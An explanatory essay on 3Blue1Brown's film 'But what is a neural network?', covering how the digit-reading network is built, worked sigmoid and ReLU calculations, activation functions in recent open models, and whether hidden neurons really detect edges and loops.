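# 3Blue1Brown's "But what is a neural network?": what the film teaches, how to check it, and how far to rely on it

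## The film and the problem it sets

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Very large and complex versions run today's chatbots and image recognisers. *But what is a neural network?* is an animated film that introduces neural networks to people with no background in the subject. Grant Sanderson, a mathematics graduate who had made calculus lessons for Khan Academy, published it on 5 October 2017 on 3Blue1Brown, his YouTube channel about mathematics. He made most of the animation with manim, a Python library he wrote.

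The current upload of *But what is a neural network?* runs for 18 minutes and 40 seconds. Wellesley College's course page, *Introduction to Neural Nets*, lists it at 19:13 and tells students to watch up to 16:26, where the explanation ends. Students who stop there miss a correction in the short conversation that follows between Sanderson and Lisha Li of Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that paid for part of the film. Li's PhD at Berkeley was on deep learning and probability, according to AI Council's *Lisha Li*. The film's network passes its sums through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When Sanderson asks about it, Li agrees that the sigmoid is old-fashioned and says that ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, is much easier to train.

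Besides taking part in the closing talk, Li let Sanderson question her at length about the material, and he thanks her for this in the description of the second film, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017). So the sponsor had some influence on the content, but it probably did no harm, because the network on screen is of a type that researchers were already studying in the 1980s.

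The film covers only how a network is built. The second film, released on 16 October 2017, covers how it learns, and two more in November explain backpropagation, the method for working out how each adjustable value should change. In 2024 Sanderson added chapters on the networks behind chatbots. The numbering differs between the films and the text versions on his website. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* lists the last part of the second film as a separate written chapter, *Analyzing our neural network*, so the third film is chapter 4 in the text versions.

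### The order of explanation

The timeline in the video description shows that Sanderson explains the network's purpose first and its formula late. He spends the first minute on how easily people read a badly drawn 3, then previews the series. He defines a neuron at 2:42 and arranges the neurons in layers at 3:35. From 5:31 to 8:38 he asks why anyone should expect layers to help, before he shows how one layer feeds the next, which a textbook would probably explain first.

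He hopes the first hidden layer (which he calls the second, because he counts the pixels as the first) will pick out small edges. The next might combine edges into loops and long lines, and the output layer might combine those into digits. A 9, for instance, has a loop at the top and a line on the right.

The arithmetic doesn't begin until 8:38, and its worked example is a neuron that should respond to one particular edge. At 11:34 Sanderson counts the adjustable values, about 13,000, and at 12:30 he briefly says what learning will mean. He introduces matrix notation at 13:26 (one index on screen at 14:45 is wrong, and the video's description corrects it). In the recap at 15:17 he describes the entire network as a single function. Sanderson spends about six of the first sixteen and a half minutes on the edges-and-loops story, first as a hope and then as the worked example, which is more time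 than he gives anything else in the film.

### Reading a digit

The task is easy to state. An image of 28 by 28 grey pixels goes in, and one of the ten digits comes out. (Sanderson's wording in the film is a number "between 0 and 10", as the transcript in Coconote's *Understanding Neural Networks and Their Learning Process* has it. The written lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, has 0 and 9.)

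Writing a program for this by hand is hard. Two people's 3s can differ at almost every pixel, so a list of which pixels should be bright is useless. Describing the shape works little better. Michael Nielsen starts from the same problem in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He gives the example of a 9, which has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Making that rule precise means deciding how open the loop can be and how far the stroke may lean, and exceptions soon turn up. Nielsen also tested a crude rule. He measured the average darkness of each digit and had a program pick the digit whose average was closest to the image's. It got 22.25% of the test images right, compared with about 10% for guessing. He writes that other simple ideas get somewhere between 20% and 50%.

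The alternative is to let a program find its own rules from examples. For digits, the examples already existed in MNIST, a free set of 70,000 labelled images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. MNIST originated in a request from the US Census Bureau, which wanted to compare ways of reading handwriting by machine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected samples from Census Bureau field staff and, as a test on a new population, from 500 high school students in Maryland. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), the students' writing was significantly harder to read in an early trial of 46 programs from 26 organisations.

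That made the test awkward, since a program could learn from one group of writers and then be tested on another. Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two groups in both the training and test sets, and also scaled and centred the digits, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. They still kept each writer's digits out of one set or the other. *Cold Case* (2019), a paper that reconstructs their method, quotes their rule for the students, which put digits from the first 250 in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set. A good test score therefore means that a program can read strangers' handwriting, but not that it can read a digit in the corner of the frame. The written lesson's demonstration, which lets visitors draw their own digits, needs an extra step to centre and resize each drawing before the network gets it.

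### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron in the film holds one number between 0 and 1, its activation. The first layer has 784 neurons, one for each pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The last layer has ten, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons each lie between them. As Nielsen says, "hidden" only means that a layer is neither input nor output.

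Every neuron after the first layer is connected to every neuron in the layer before it. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the earlier neuron's activation, and the later neuron adds up the results. To detect a short horizontal edge, a neuron can have positive weights for the pixels along the edge and negative weights for the pixels just above and below it. The sum is then large for a thin bright line on a dark background, but not for a big bright blob. A number called the bias is added to this weighted sum to set how large it must be before the neuron becomes active. With a bias of -10, the weighted sum must be more than 10.

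Training means finding good values for all the weights and biases. They start out random, and the computer runs the network on thousands of images labeled with the correct digit. It measures the error on each image by comparing the ten output activations with the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Then it works out which small change to all the weights and biases would reduce the average error fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many times. In *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, Sanderson compares this to a ball rolling down a hill.

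### Sanderson's choices and his reasons for them

Sanderson says early on that he wants to present the network "not as a buzzword but as a piece of math", and that viewers should come away feeling there is a reason for its structure. Most of his choices follow from that aim. He first asks viewers to think of a neuron only as "a thing that holds a number", which leaves out the biology and is easier to picture than the definition a programmer needs. He gives that definition near the end, when he says it is more accurate to think of a neuron as a function that takes in the previous layer's activations and returns a number.

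He is also careful when comparing neural networks to the brain. In the film, he calls the way one layer activates the next "loosely analogous" to biological neurons setting off others. The written lesson makes a stronger claim, introducing neural networks as programs that mimic the structure of the brain. The film's wording is the better guide because nothing in the calculation depends on the comparison.

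Digit recognition was already the standard first example, and Sanderson says he is happy to stay with it because viewers can then download code and try it. He also keeps to the simplest kind of network, which he describes as a necessary step towards any of the stronger modern ones, though he doesn't argue for this in the film. He says he chose two hidden layers because they suited the story he wanted to tell, and 16 neurons because that number fitted on the screen, so neither figure should be taken as engineering advice.

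He also invites viewers to imagine setting all 13,000 values by hand, so that one layer actually finds edges and the next finds patterns. He thinks someone with a feel for what the weights mean has a place to start when a network fails, and can check their assumptions when it succeeds for reasons they didn't expect.

Grant Sanderson's emphasis on layers seems to reflect his taste as well as his teaching. In a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the layered structure the most beautiful thing about neural networks, because the same mathematics runs at every layer while the layers appear to do quite different things.

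### What comes from Nielsen's book

Sanderson recommends Nielsen's book in the first film's description and aloud near the end of the second film. In the second film's description, he says that the book walks through the code behind his example. The example clearly draws on Nielsen's. Both networks have 784 inputs and ten outputs, use sigmoid neurons, train on MNIST, and take the highest output as the answer. Both also give the pen stroke high values, although Nielsen shows dark ink on white paper, with black as 1, and Sanderson shows white strokes on black, with white as 1.

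Nielsen's program is 74 lines of Python, not counting comments and blank lines. With one hidden layer of 30 neurons it reached 95.42% on the test images, and with 100 neurons 96.59%. Both figures are the best of three runs, and he warns that some readers got noticeably worse results. Sanderson reports about 96% for his own network, which has two hidden layers and roughly a sixth as many adjustable values as Nielsen's larger one. In the second film, Sanderson says the book has the code for "this exact example", which is slightly off. Nielsen's program takes the layer sizes as a list, so changing one line from [784, 30, 10] to [784, 16, 16, 10] produces the film's network. The code is for Python 2.7 and needs small repairs to run on a current installation.

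Sanderson also left out Nielsen's reason for using the sigmoid. Nielsen begins with the perceptron, an older artificial neuron whose output is either 0 or 1. A tiny change to one of its weights can flip the output and disrupt everything after it, which makes it hard to improve a network gradually. The sigmoid solves this because a small change in a weight then makes only a small change in the output. In the film, Sanderson introduces the sigmoid only as a way to keep activations between 0 and 1. He doesn't explain why they vary smoothly until the second film.

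In the same chapter, Nielsen uses a forerunner of the edges-and-loops story only to explain why the network has ten outputs. Four would be enough, since four neurons that are each on or off can make 16 combinations, but trying both shows that ten work better. To suggest why, he asks the reader to suppose "for the sake of argument" that four hidden neurons each detect one piece of a 0. If all four are active, the digit is probably a 0. With only four outputs, the first would have to determine the leading binary digit of the answer, which has no obvious connection with any shape. He then calls this explanation "just a heuristic" and adds that nothing forces the network to work that way.

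The idea of several levels comes at the end of the chapter, in an example about detecting faces. The question of whether there is an eye at the top left breaks down into whether there is an eyebrow, eyelashes or an iris, and so on down to questions that can be answered from the pixels with a single neuron. Nielsen says this isn't a realistic way to detect faces either. He is much less tentative about deep networks in general. He writes that they do better than shallow ones on many problems, and that the reason "of course" is that they can build up a hierarchy of concepts.

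The film's story in effect combines the two passages, with the pieces of digits from one and the levels from the other. Sanderson hedges it as well, with "in a perfect world" and "hope", and he tells viewers that whether the trained network really works like this is a separate question, which he leaves for the second film. Nielsen used the pieces of a 0 for a few paragraphs to answer a side question about outputs, but Sanderson designed his network around the story, with one hidden layer for the edges and another for the loops.

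## Calculating the output of the film's network by hand

The film's network uses only multiplication, addition and the sigmoid, so anyone with a calculator can check its output. Calculating the output for a whole digit takes 12,960 multiplications, or 18 hours at five seconds each, but a patch of 15 pixels is enough to show every step.

### One neuron

Take a neuron with incoming activations a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b. Its activation takes two lines to work out:

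z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number e is about 2.718. When z is large and positive, e^(−z) is tiny and the activation is close to 1. When z is very negative, e^(−z) is huge and the activation is close to 0. At z = 0, the activation is exactly 0.5.

Sanderson colours the edge detector's positive weights blue and its negative weights red. The same pattern is easy to check by hand with round numbers. In this example, the edge lies in a patch of three rows of five pixels. Each pixel in the middle row has a weight of +1, each pixel in the rows above and below has a weight of −1, and the image's other 769 pixels have a weight of 0. The bias is −3.

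If only the middle row is lit, the weighted sum is 5. Adding the bias gives 5 − 3 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the neuron is active. If the whole patch is lit, the middle row still adds 5 but the other two rows take away 10. The total is 5 − 10 − 3 = −8, and σ(−8) is about 0.0003.

Only the negative weights make the neuron's activation differ between a thin line and a blob. If they were 0, the lit row and the lit patch would both give 5 − 3 = 2 and an activation of 0.88.

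With a bias of −3, a broken line with three of its five pixels lit gives a total of 0 and an activation of 0.5. A line that steps down a row after three pixels gives a total of 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 and an activation of 0.12. A complete line one row too low gives a total of −8, the same as the blob, so this neuron detects a line in only one place.

### A whole layer in one step

All five pixels in a row have the same weight, so we can replace them with their sum. This reduces the patch to three numbers, and the neuron above, the "line neuron", has the weights −1, 1 and −1.

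Now add a second neuron that looks for the opposite pattern, two bright rows with a dark row between them. This "gap neuron" has the weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −8. With the weights in a grid, one row for each neuron, and the other numbers in columns, a patch with only its middle row lit looks like this:

```
W = [ -1   1  -1 ]     a = [ 0 ]     b = [ -3 ]
    [  1  -1   1 ]         [ 5 ]         [ -8 ]
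                           [ 0 ]
```

To multiply W by a, take one row of W, multiply each entry by the matching entry of a, and add up the results. The top row gives 5 and the bottom row gives −5. Adding the biases gives 2 and −13, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.88 and 0.000002. The whole step fits in one line:

a′ = σ(Wa + b)

Here a′ is the column of new activations, and σ applies to each entry separately. The film writes the old and new columns as a⁽⁰⁾ and a⁽¹⁾, where the superscripts give the layer. Programs that use this matrix form also run faster, because software libraries do matrix multiplication very efficiently.

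The column of biases shown at 14:45 contains an error. Its last entry has the index n, which belongs to the last neuron of the earlier layer. 3Blue1Brown's correction changes the index to k, for the last neuron of the later layer. Each neuron in the later layer has one bias, so b must have as many entries as that layer has neurons. In the example, b has two entries and a has three. In the film's first step, b has 16 entries and a has 784.

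### Counting to 13,002

The film's network performs this step three times. Each step uses one weight for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers and one bias for every neuron in the later layer.

| Step | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
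| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

The network has 13,002 weights and biases in total. About 97% of them belong to the first hidden layer, because an image has so many pixels. The second hidden layer, which in Sanderson's story finds loops, has only 272.

Written out in full, the network is

output = σ(W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

where x is the column of 784 pixel values and the output is a column of ten numbers. This is what Sanderson means when he calls the network "just a function". After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so the same image always gives the same ten numbers, and the network keeps no memory of earlier images.

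The formula doesn't make the ten outputs add up to 1, so an output of 0.9 for the digit 3 is not a 90% probability, and two digits can both score 0.9. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output. Because the sigmoid always turns a larger sum into a larger activation, someone working by hand could skip it in the last layer and still get the same digit.

### Why a network needs a non-linear function

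It might seem possible to leave out the other sigmoids too. Without them, two layers in a row would calculate

W₂(W₁a + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)a + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single grid of weights and W₂b₁ + b₂ is a single column of biases, so the two layers do no more than one layer could. The film's network would reduce to one step from 784 pixels to ten outputs, with 7,840 weights and 10 biases.

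The patch shows what the network would lose. We can add a "stripe neuron" to the next layer that should be active when either the line neuron or the gap neuron is. It has a weight of 10 for each and a bias of −5.

| Lit pixels | Line neuron: sum, activation | Gap neuron: sum, activation | Stripe neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row | 2, 0.88 | −13, 0.000002 | 0.98 |
| Top and bottom rows | −13, 0.000002 | 2, 0.88 | 0.98 |
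| All | −8, 0.0003 | −3, 0.05 | 0.01 |
| None | −3, 0.05 | −8, 0.0003 | 0.01 |

With the sigmoids in place, the stripe neuron separates the striped patches from the plain ones. Without them, it would receive the raw sums, which add up to −11 in every row of the table, so it would output the same value for all four patches.

Without a non-linear function, no choice of weights can make a network score both striped patches high and both plain patches (fully lit and blank) low. The fully lit patch is the two striped patches added together, pixel by pixel, so the scores of the two striped patches must add up to the same total as the scores of the two plain ones.

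Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU separates the patches even more cleanly. The line and gap neurons together then give 2 for each striped patch and 0 for each plain one.

### What the slope does to training

If both functions work, the choice between them depends on training, which relies on small changes. Suppose the computer raises the weight of one pixel in the middle row by 0.1. When only that row is lit, the line neuron's sum goes from 2 to 2.1 and its activation rises by 0.01. When the whole patch is lit, the sum goes from −8 to −7.9 and the activation rises by about 0.00004, nearly 300 times less.

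The slope of the sigmoid explains this. It equals σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls to about 0.00005 at z = 10. A small slope does no harm when the neuron's output is already useful, but it also weakens the correction to a neuron that is far off. The problem grows in a deep network because the correction to an early weight includes one slope for each layer from the output back to that weight. Ten sigmoid layers multiply the correction by at most 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million, unless large weights compensate. The film's network has only three such steps, so it trains well enough.

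The flat ends of the sigmoid still matter in new designs. *GHC* (2026), a paper on how large models mix parallel streams of data, looks at a sigmoid used as a gate that can shut off a stream. The gate shuts as the sigmoid approaches 0, where its slope also approaches 0, so the training signal is weakest when the stream is off. The paper compares the sigmoid with a function that still has a slope of 0.5 when the gate is at 0.

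ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive sum. In the film's closing conversation, Li gives no theory for why ReLU succeeded. She says that sigmoids were very hard to train at some point, people tried ReLU, and it happened to work very well for extremely deep networks.

3Blue1Brown's written lesson goes further than Li and wrongly says that the output of ReLU never flattens out, so changing the weights "always gives useful feedback". This is true only for positive sums. The same text defines ReLU as 0 for any negative input, so its slope there is also 0. For the fully lit patch, the line neuron's output with ReLU is 0 at a sum of −8 and still 0 at −7.9, so it gives no signal where the sigmoid gave a very weak one.

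A ReLU neuron can stop learning. Suppose one oversized training step moves the line neuron's bias to −6. No image can give it a weighted sum above 5, so its total is never more than −1. Its output and slope are therefore 0 for every image, and the training errors no longer change its weights or bias. For a neuron in the first hidden layer this is permanent, because the pixels don't change during training. A neuron in a later layer may recover if the layer before it changes enough to make its total positive again. The risk is limited, because a neuron gets some feedback if even one training image gives it a positive total.

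### What open models use in 2025 and 2026

Li's correction is itself out of date for the largest models, although those models' calculations are still close to the ones in the film. Sanderson and Sun's lesson *How might LLMs store facts* (2024) covers the multilayer perceptrons inside language models, which are blocks of weighted sums with a non-linear function in between. According to *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026), the weight matrices in these blocks make up most of a model's parameters.

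The transformer, the design behind today's language models, originally used ReLU in these blocks. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) reports that BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a smoother function called GELU, and that many later models use SwiGLU, which is built on another smooth function, SiLU.

All of these are close relatives of the film's two functions. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU in the same form, as the sum z multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. For ReLU, the gate jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. For GELU, it is the probability that a random value from a standard bell curve is below z. For SiLU, it is the film's sigmoid, so SiLU is simply z × σ(z). The sums from the edge detector show how the functions differ:

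| Function | Value at −8 | Slope at −8 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 1 |
| SiLU | −0.003 | −0.002 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 1 |

For large positive sums, GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU. They differ below 0, where ReLU outputs exactly 0 for every sum (*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, 2026). As the sum decreases from 0, SiLU's output falls to about −0.28 and then rises back towards 0. A SiLU neuron with a negative sum therefore nearly always has some slope to learn from, although at −8 the slope is very small.

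With SwiGLU, each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate sum g and a second sum u, using different weights for each, and outputs SiLU(g) × u. If g were the line neuron's weighted sum, a lit middle row would multiply u by 1.76, and a fully lit patch would multiply it by −0.003, nearly erasing it. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated function and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as models that use it. OpenAI used a version with extra limits on its values, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of open models from November 2026 that also uses SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use the same arrangement with GELU in place of SiLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026).

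Two exceptions are NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which squares the output of ReLU and has no biases in its linear layers, and *Motif 3* (2026), which uses another function, PolyNorm.

The plain sigmoid is still used too. Many large models contain hundreds of alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. Nemotron 3 Nano's router scores the experts with the sigmoid, and so does the router in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which picks 16 of 896 experts, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). DeepSeek's router also used the sigmoid, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces it with the square root of softplus, a smoothed ReLU. So Li was right that few modern networks use the sigmoid for a neuron's output, but it is still common as a gate or a score.

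Kimi K3's activation function also lacks one of ReLU's advantages, because it flattens out for large sums. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the function as SiTU-GLU. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which is SwiGLU with smooth limits of 4 on the gate's size and 25 on u, so each unit's output stays between −100 and 100. At a gate sum of 10, the gate's slope is about 0.03, compared with 1 for SiLU. The limits stop values from growing out of control as they pass through many layers, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report.

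Small experiments suggest that the limits have little effect on performance. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* also compares two models with 393 million parameters, trained on the same data. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with SwiGLU scored 65.13% and the one with SiTU-GLU scored 64.85%. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained still smaller models with a function that doesn't keep growing, and the losses stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. But models already trained with SwiGLU were sensitive to having their large positive values suppressed. Networks seem to adapt to whichever function they train with, at least at sizes thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

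## Testing whether the layers detect edges and loops

In 3Blue1Brown's film, Sanderson doesn't say whether the layers actually detect edges and loops, though he warns at 2:37 that the network will fall short of a couple of hopes. He says in the second film, *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, and again in the written lesson, that the network reads digits well but doesn't do so by finding little edges.

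### Sanderson's answer

The trained network gets about 96% of new images right. According to 3Blue1Brown's written lesson, changing the hidden layers can raise this to about 98%, and more sophisticated networks reach 99.75%. Sanderson is inclined to forgive many of the mistakes because people also find those digits hard to read.

Sanderson then draws the weights of the first hidden layer as pictures. If the layer detected edges, each picture would show a small edge somewhere in the frame. Instead they look "almost random", with some loose patterns. He thinks training settled in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, and that this setting handles most images without picking up "more generalizable patterns". That wording is a little harsh, because although the patterns don't resemble anything a person would use, they do carry over to strangers' handwriting. Otherwise the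 score on new images would be much lower.

Sanderson also feeds the network an image of random noise. The network outputs a 5, as confidently as it does for a real 5. He attributes this to the training, in which every image was a clear, centred digit and the error measure never favoured an uncertain answer. The training images included no examples of "none of these", for which the target would have been ten low outputs.

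In the same lesson, he says he tells the story anyway because he means this network as a starting point rather than an end goal. This is a fair defence, since the story gives people a reason to want layers and some later networks work roughly as it describes.

The film's own numbers already made it unlikely that each neuron in the first hidden layer detects a particular edge. Sanderson imagines a 9 lighting up 8 to 10 edge neurons, and the layer has only 16, which leaves 6 to 8 for every other edge in the other nine digits. The hand-set detector in the previous section covers 15 pixels and responds to a line in only one place. Sixteen of those, without overlapping, would cover 240 of the 784 pixels, and each would detect lines in only one direction.

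### Drawing the weights

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one for each pixel, so anyone can lay them out as a picture of the same size as the image. In Nielsen's program, with the layer sizes changed to the film's, this line produces the picture for neuron i after training:

```
picture = net.weights[0][i].reshape(28, 28)
```

It helps to show positive weights in one colour and negative weights in another, and to use the same colour scale for all 16 pictures so that a neuron with tiny weights doesn't look as striking as one with large weights. An edge detector would appear as a short stripe of one colour with the other colour on both sides, and almost nothing elsewhere.

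Scikit-learn also has a ready-made script, *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*. In about seven seconds, it trains a network with 40 hidden neurons on 21,000 images, gets 95.3% of the test images right, and draws 16 of the pictures. Setting `hidden_layer_sizes` to `(16, 16)` and `activation` to `"logistic"`, the library's name for the sigmoid, gives the film's layers. The script's 4 by 4 grid then shows every neuron in the first hidden layer. These pictures won't match the film's, because scikit-learn starts from much smaller weights and slightly penalises large ones. According to the script's page, longer training would make the pictures much smoother.

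Readers who don't want to run code can use the demonstration in the written lesson, where clicking on a neuron in the first hidden layer shows its weights. Sanderson suggests drawing a 3 and slowly extending it into an 8. At some point the network's answer changes, and readers can see which neurons change with it.

The method works only for the first hidden layer. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 16 weights, which connect it to other neurons instead of pixels, so a picture of them can't show a loop. For this problem, 3b1b's *network.py* has a function that starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels for up to 100 steps to raise the activations of chosen neurons. If a neuron stood for an upper loop, the image should start to look like one. The written lesson reports only the weight pictures, so its evidence against edges is more direct than its evidence against loops.

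### Agarwal's replication

The second film shows only seven of the pictures. Nityesh Agarwal, a freelance writer new to deep learning, wanted a full set and describes making one in *WTH does a neural network even learn?* He hoped to assemble all ten digits from the pictures, like Lego blocks.

Agarwal trained Nielsen's network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons and drew a picture for each neuron. He found no recognisable parts of digits, only blobs in apparently random places. He also looked at which hidden neurons mattered most for particular digits. For a 0, two of the three neurons with the largest positive weights had a positive boundary around a negative centre, which suits the shape of a 0. He couldn't describe the third. For an 8, most of the output neuron's weights were negative, so the network seems to recognise an 8 largely by what is missing. He concludes that none of the pictures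 make sense, which is slightly too strong given the two that suit a 0.

He also made the hidden layer smaller:

| Hidden neurons | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.43% |
| 5 | 86.65% |
| 4 | 83.73% |
| 3 | 58.75% |
| 2 | 22.80% |

Ten neurons are too few to detect a useful range of edges in different positions, yet they reach 93% accuracy. Accuracy drops sharply from four neurons to three. Four on-or-off neurons have 16 combinations, enough for ten digits, as with Nielsen's four outputs, while three have only eight. Activations can also take values in between, so eight isn't a strict limit, but the drop suggests that small networks encode each digit as a combination of neurons, and that no neuron needs to stand for a part that a person could name.

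Agarwal's last comparison is the most useful for interpreting the film. He trained the same network twice. The second time, he added regularisation, which penalises large weights, and divided the random starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs. He was "shocked" by how different the pictures were. The comparison shows that the pictures' appearance depends partly on how the network is trained. But he made both changes at once and chose the pairs of pictures that showed the contrast best, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes or show how typical the difference is.

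Viewers can also read too much into such pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of brain activity from the usual statistics. A simple precaution is to draw the same 16 pictures before training and compare them with the trained ones, because a pattern that appears in both was not learned from the digits. It also helps to repeat the training from several random starts.

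### Why the film's pictures look random

The network has no built-in preference for edges. According to the written lesson, nothing in the training uses information about which pixels are next to each other. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, people could no longer read the digits, but the network would learn them just as well, because each pixel has its own weight and all the weights are initialized the same way. Any smooth shapes in the pictures of the weights must therefore come from the training images.

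The training settings probably explain much of the rest. By default, Sanderson's code draws each starting weight and bias from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It goes through the training images 30 times in batches of ten, with a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) of 3.0. It has no weight decay, which would shrink every weight a little at each step. After each batch, a weight w changes like this:

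w ← w − (3.0 / 10) × (the sum of δ × a over the ten images)

Here a is the activation that the weight multiplies, which in the first hidden layer is the brightness of a pixel. The other factor, δ, is the rate at which the error on that image changes as the neuron's sum changes. 3Blue1Brown's lesson on backpropagation gives the same rule in words, which is to adjust each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies.

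If a pixel is black in every training image, a is always 0 and the weight never changes. In MNIST's 60,000 training images, 67 of the 784 pixels are always black, nearly all of them near the border. With the data loaded as in scikit-learn's script, `(X[:60000].max(axis=0) == 0).sum()` counts them. Many other pixels are bright in only a few images, so their weights hardly change either. The pictures should therefore have random speckles around the border and any learned pattern in the middle. This fits Sanderson's remark in the second film, which Agarwal quotes, about very loose patterns in the middle.

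The large starting weights also slow learning for the pixels that do light up. With weights of variance 1, the variance of a neuron's starting sum is the total of the squared pixel values, plus 1 for the bias. MNIST's pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the average squared value is about 0.13² + 0.31², or 0.11. Over 784 pixels this comes to about 88, or 89 with the bias. The square root of 89 is about 9, so a typical starting sum is about 9 above or below zero.

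At a sum of 9, the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.0001. Roughly six in ten starting sums are above 5 or below -5, where the slope is less than 0.007. Training still works, because the remaining neurons respond and a neuron that is stuck for one image may not be stuck for another. But many of the random starting weights can remain little changed after all 30 passes, even those for pixels in the middle of the picture.

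Agarwal's alternative start changes both effects by dividing the initial weights by 28, the square root of 784. This cuts the typical weight to about 0.04 and the typical weighted sum to about 0.3, where the sigmoid is near its steepest. The border weights stay random, but they are 28 times smaller and barely show beside the learned ones. Weight decay, the usual kind of regularisation, then shrinks them further.

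The same settings may contribute to the network's confident answer of 5 for noise. If every brightness is equally likely for each pixel, the noise is on average almost four times as bright as a digit, and it lights the pixels that were black throughout training. The 67 untouched weights on those pixels add nothing to a neuron's sum for any training image, but for noise they typically raise or lower it by almost 5, enough to move it from the middle of the sigmoid to one of its flat ends. The hidden neurons then end up close to 0 or 1, as they often do for real digits, and the later layers may produce an equally definite answer. The digit would depend on the random starting weights, so another training run might produce a network that labels noise as a 3.

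This explanation is inferred from the code's default settings, which may not be exactly those used for the network in the film. The code loads finished weights from a saved file, and it also lists files for a version with ReLU and what seems to be one with 36 hidden neurons. Anyone with a trained copy can test the part about the border by setting the weights of the 67 pixels to 0, which leaves every answer on the training images unchanged. If the network still classifies noise as a 5 with high confidence, those weights aren't the cause.

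### Networks that do learn edges

The written lesson ends with the question of how a network could apply a pattern learned in one part of an image to every other part, and names convolutional networks as the best-known answer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, perhaps 5 by 5, across the whole image. One grid can detect the same edge anywhere, so a few grids can do what would take hundreds of neurons in the film's design. Each weight in a grid also passes over the bright parts of the image, so none keeps its random starting value for lack of bright pixels.

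The first half of the story holds up well in these networks. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of a convolutional network trained on photographs and found edges and corners in the early layers and parts of objects, such as dog faces, in later ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) traced the weights between neurons in InceptionV1, also trained on photographs, and described edge and curve detectors that later layers combine into detectors for things like dog heads and car wheels. Sanderson hoped for the same steps, with loops and digits in place of curves and wheels.

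But some neurons deeper in the network responded to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads unrelated concepts over the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, usually by training a second model.

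### Whether one neuron stands for one thing

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that work, said they had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. By his count, 99% to 100% are in the retrained version. He reports that a network with fewer neurons makes broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. As with Agarwal's digits, readability depended on how the network was built and trained. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier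 to understand* (2026).

Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. A neuron in their SwiGLU blocks can have a positive or a negative output, so he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says these figures are rough and depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

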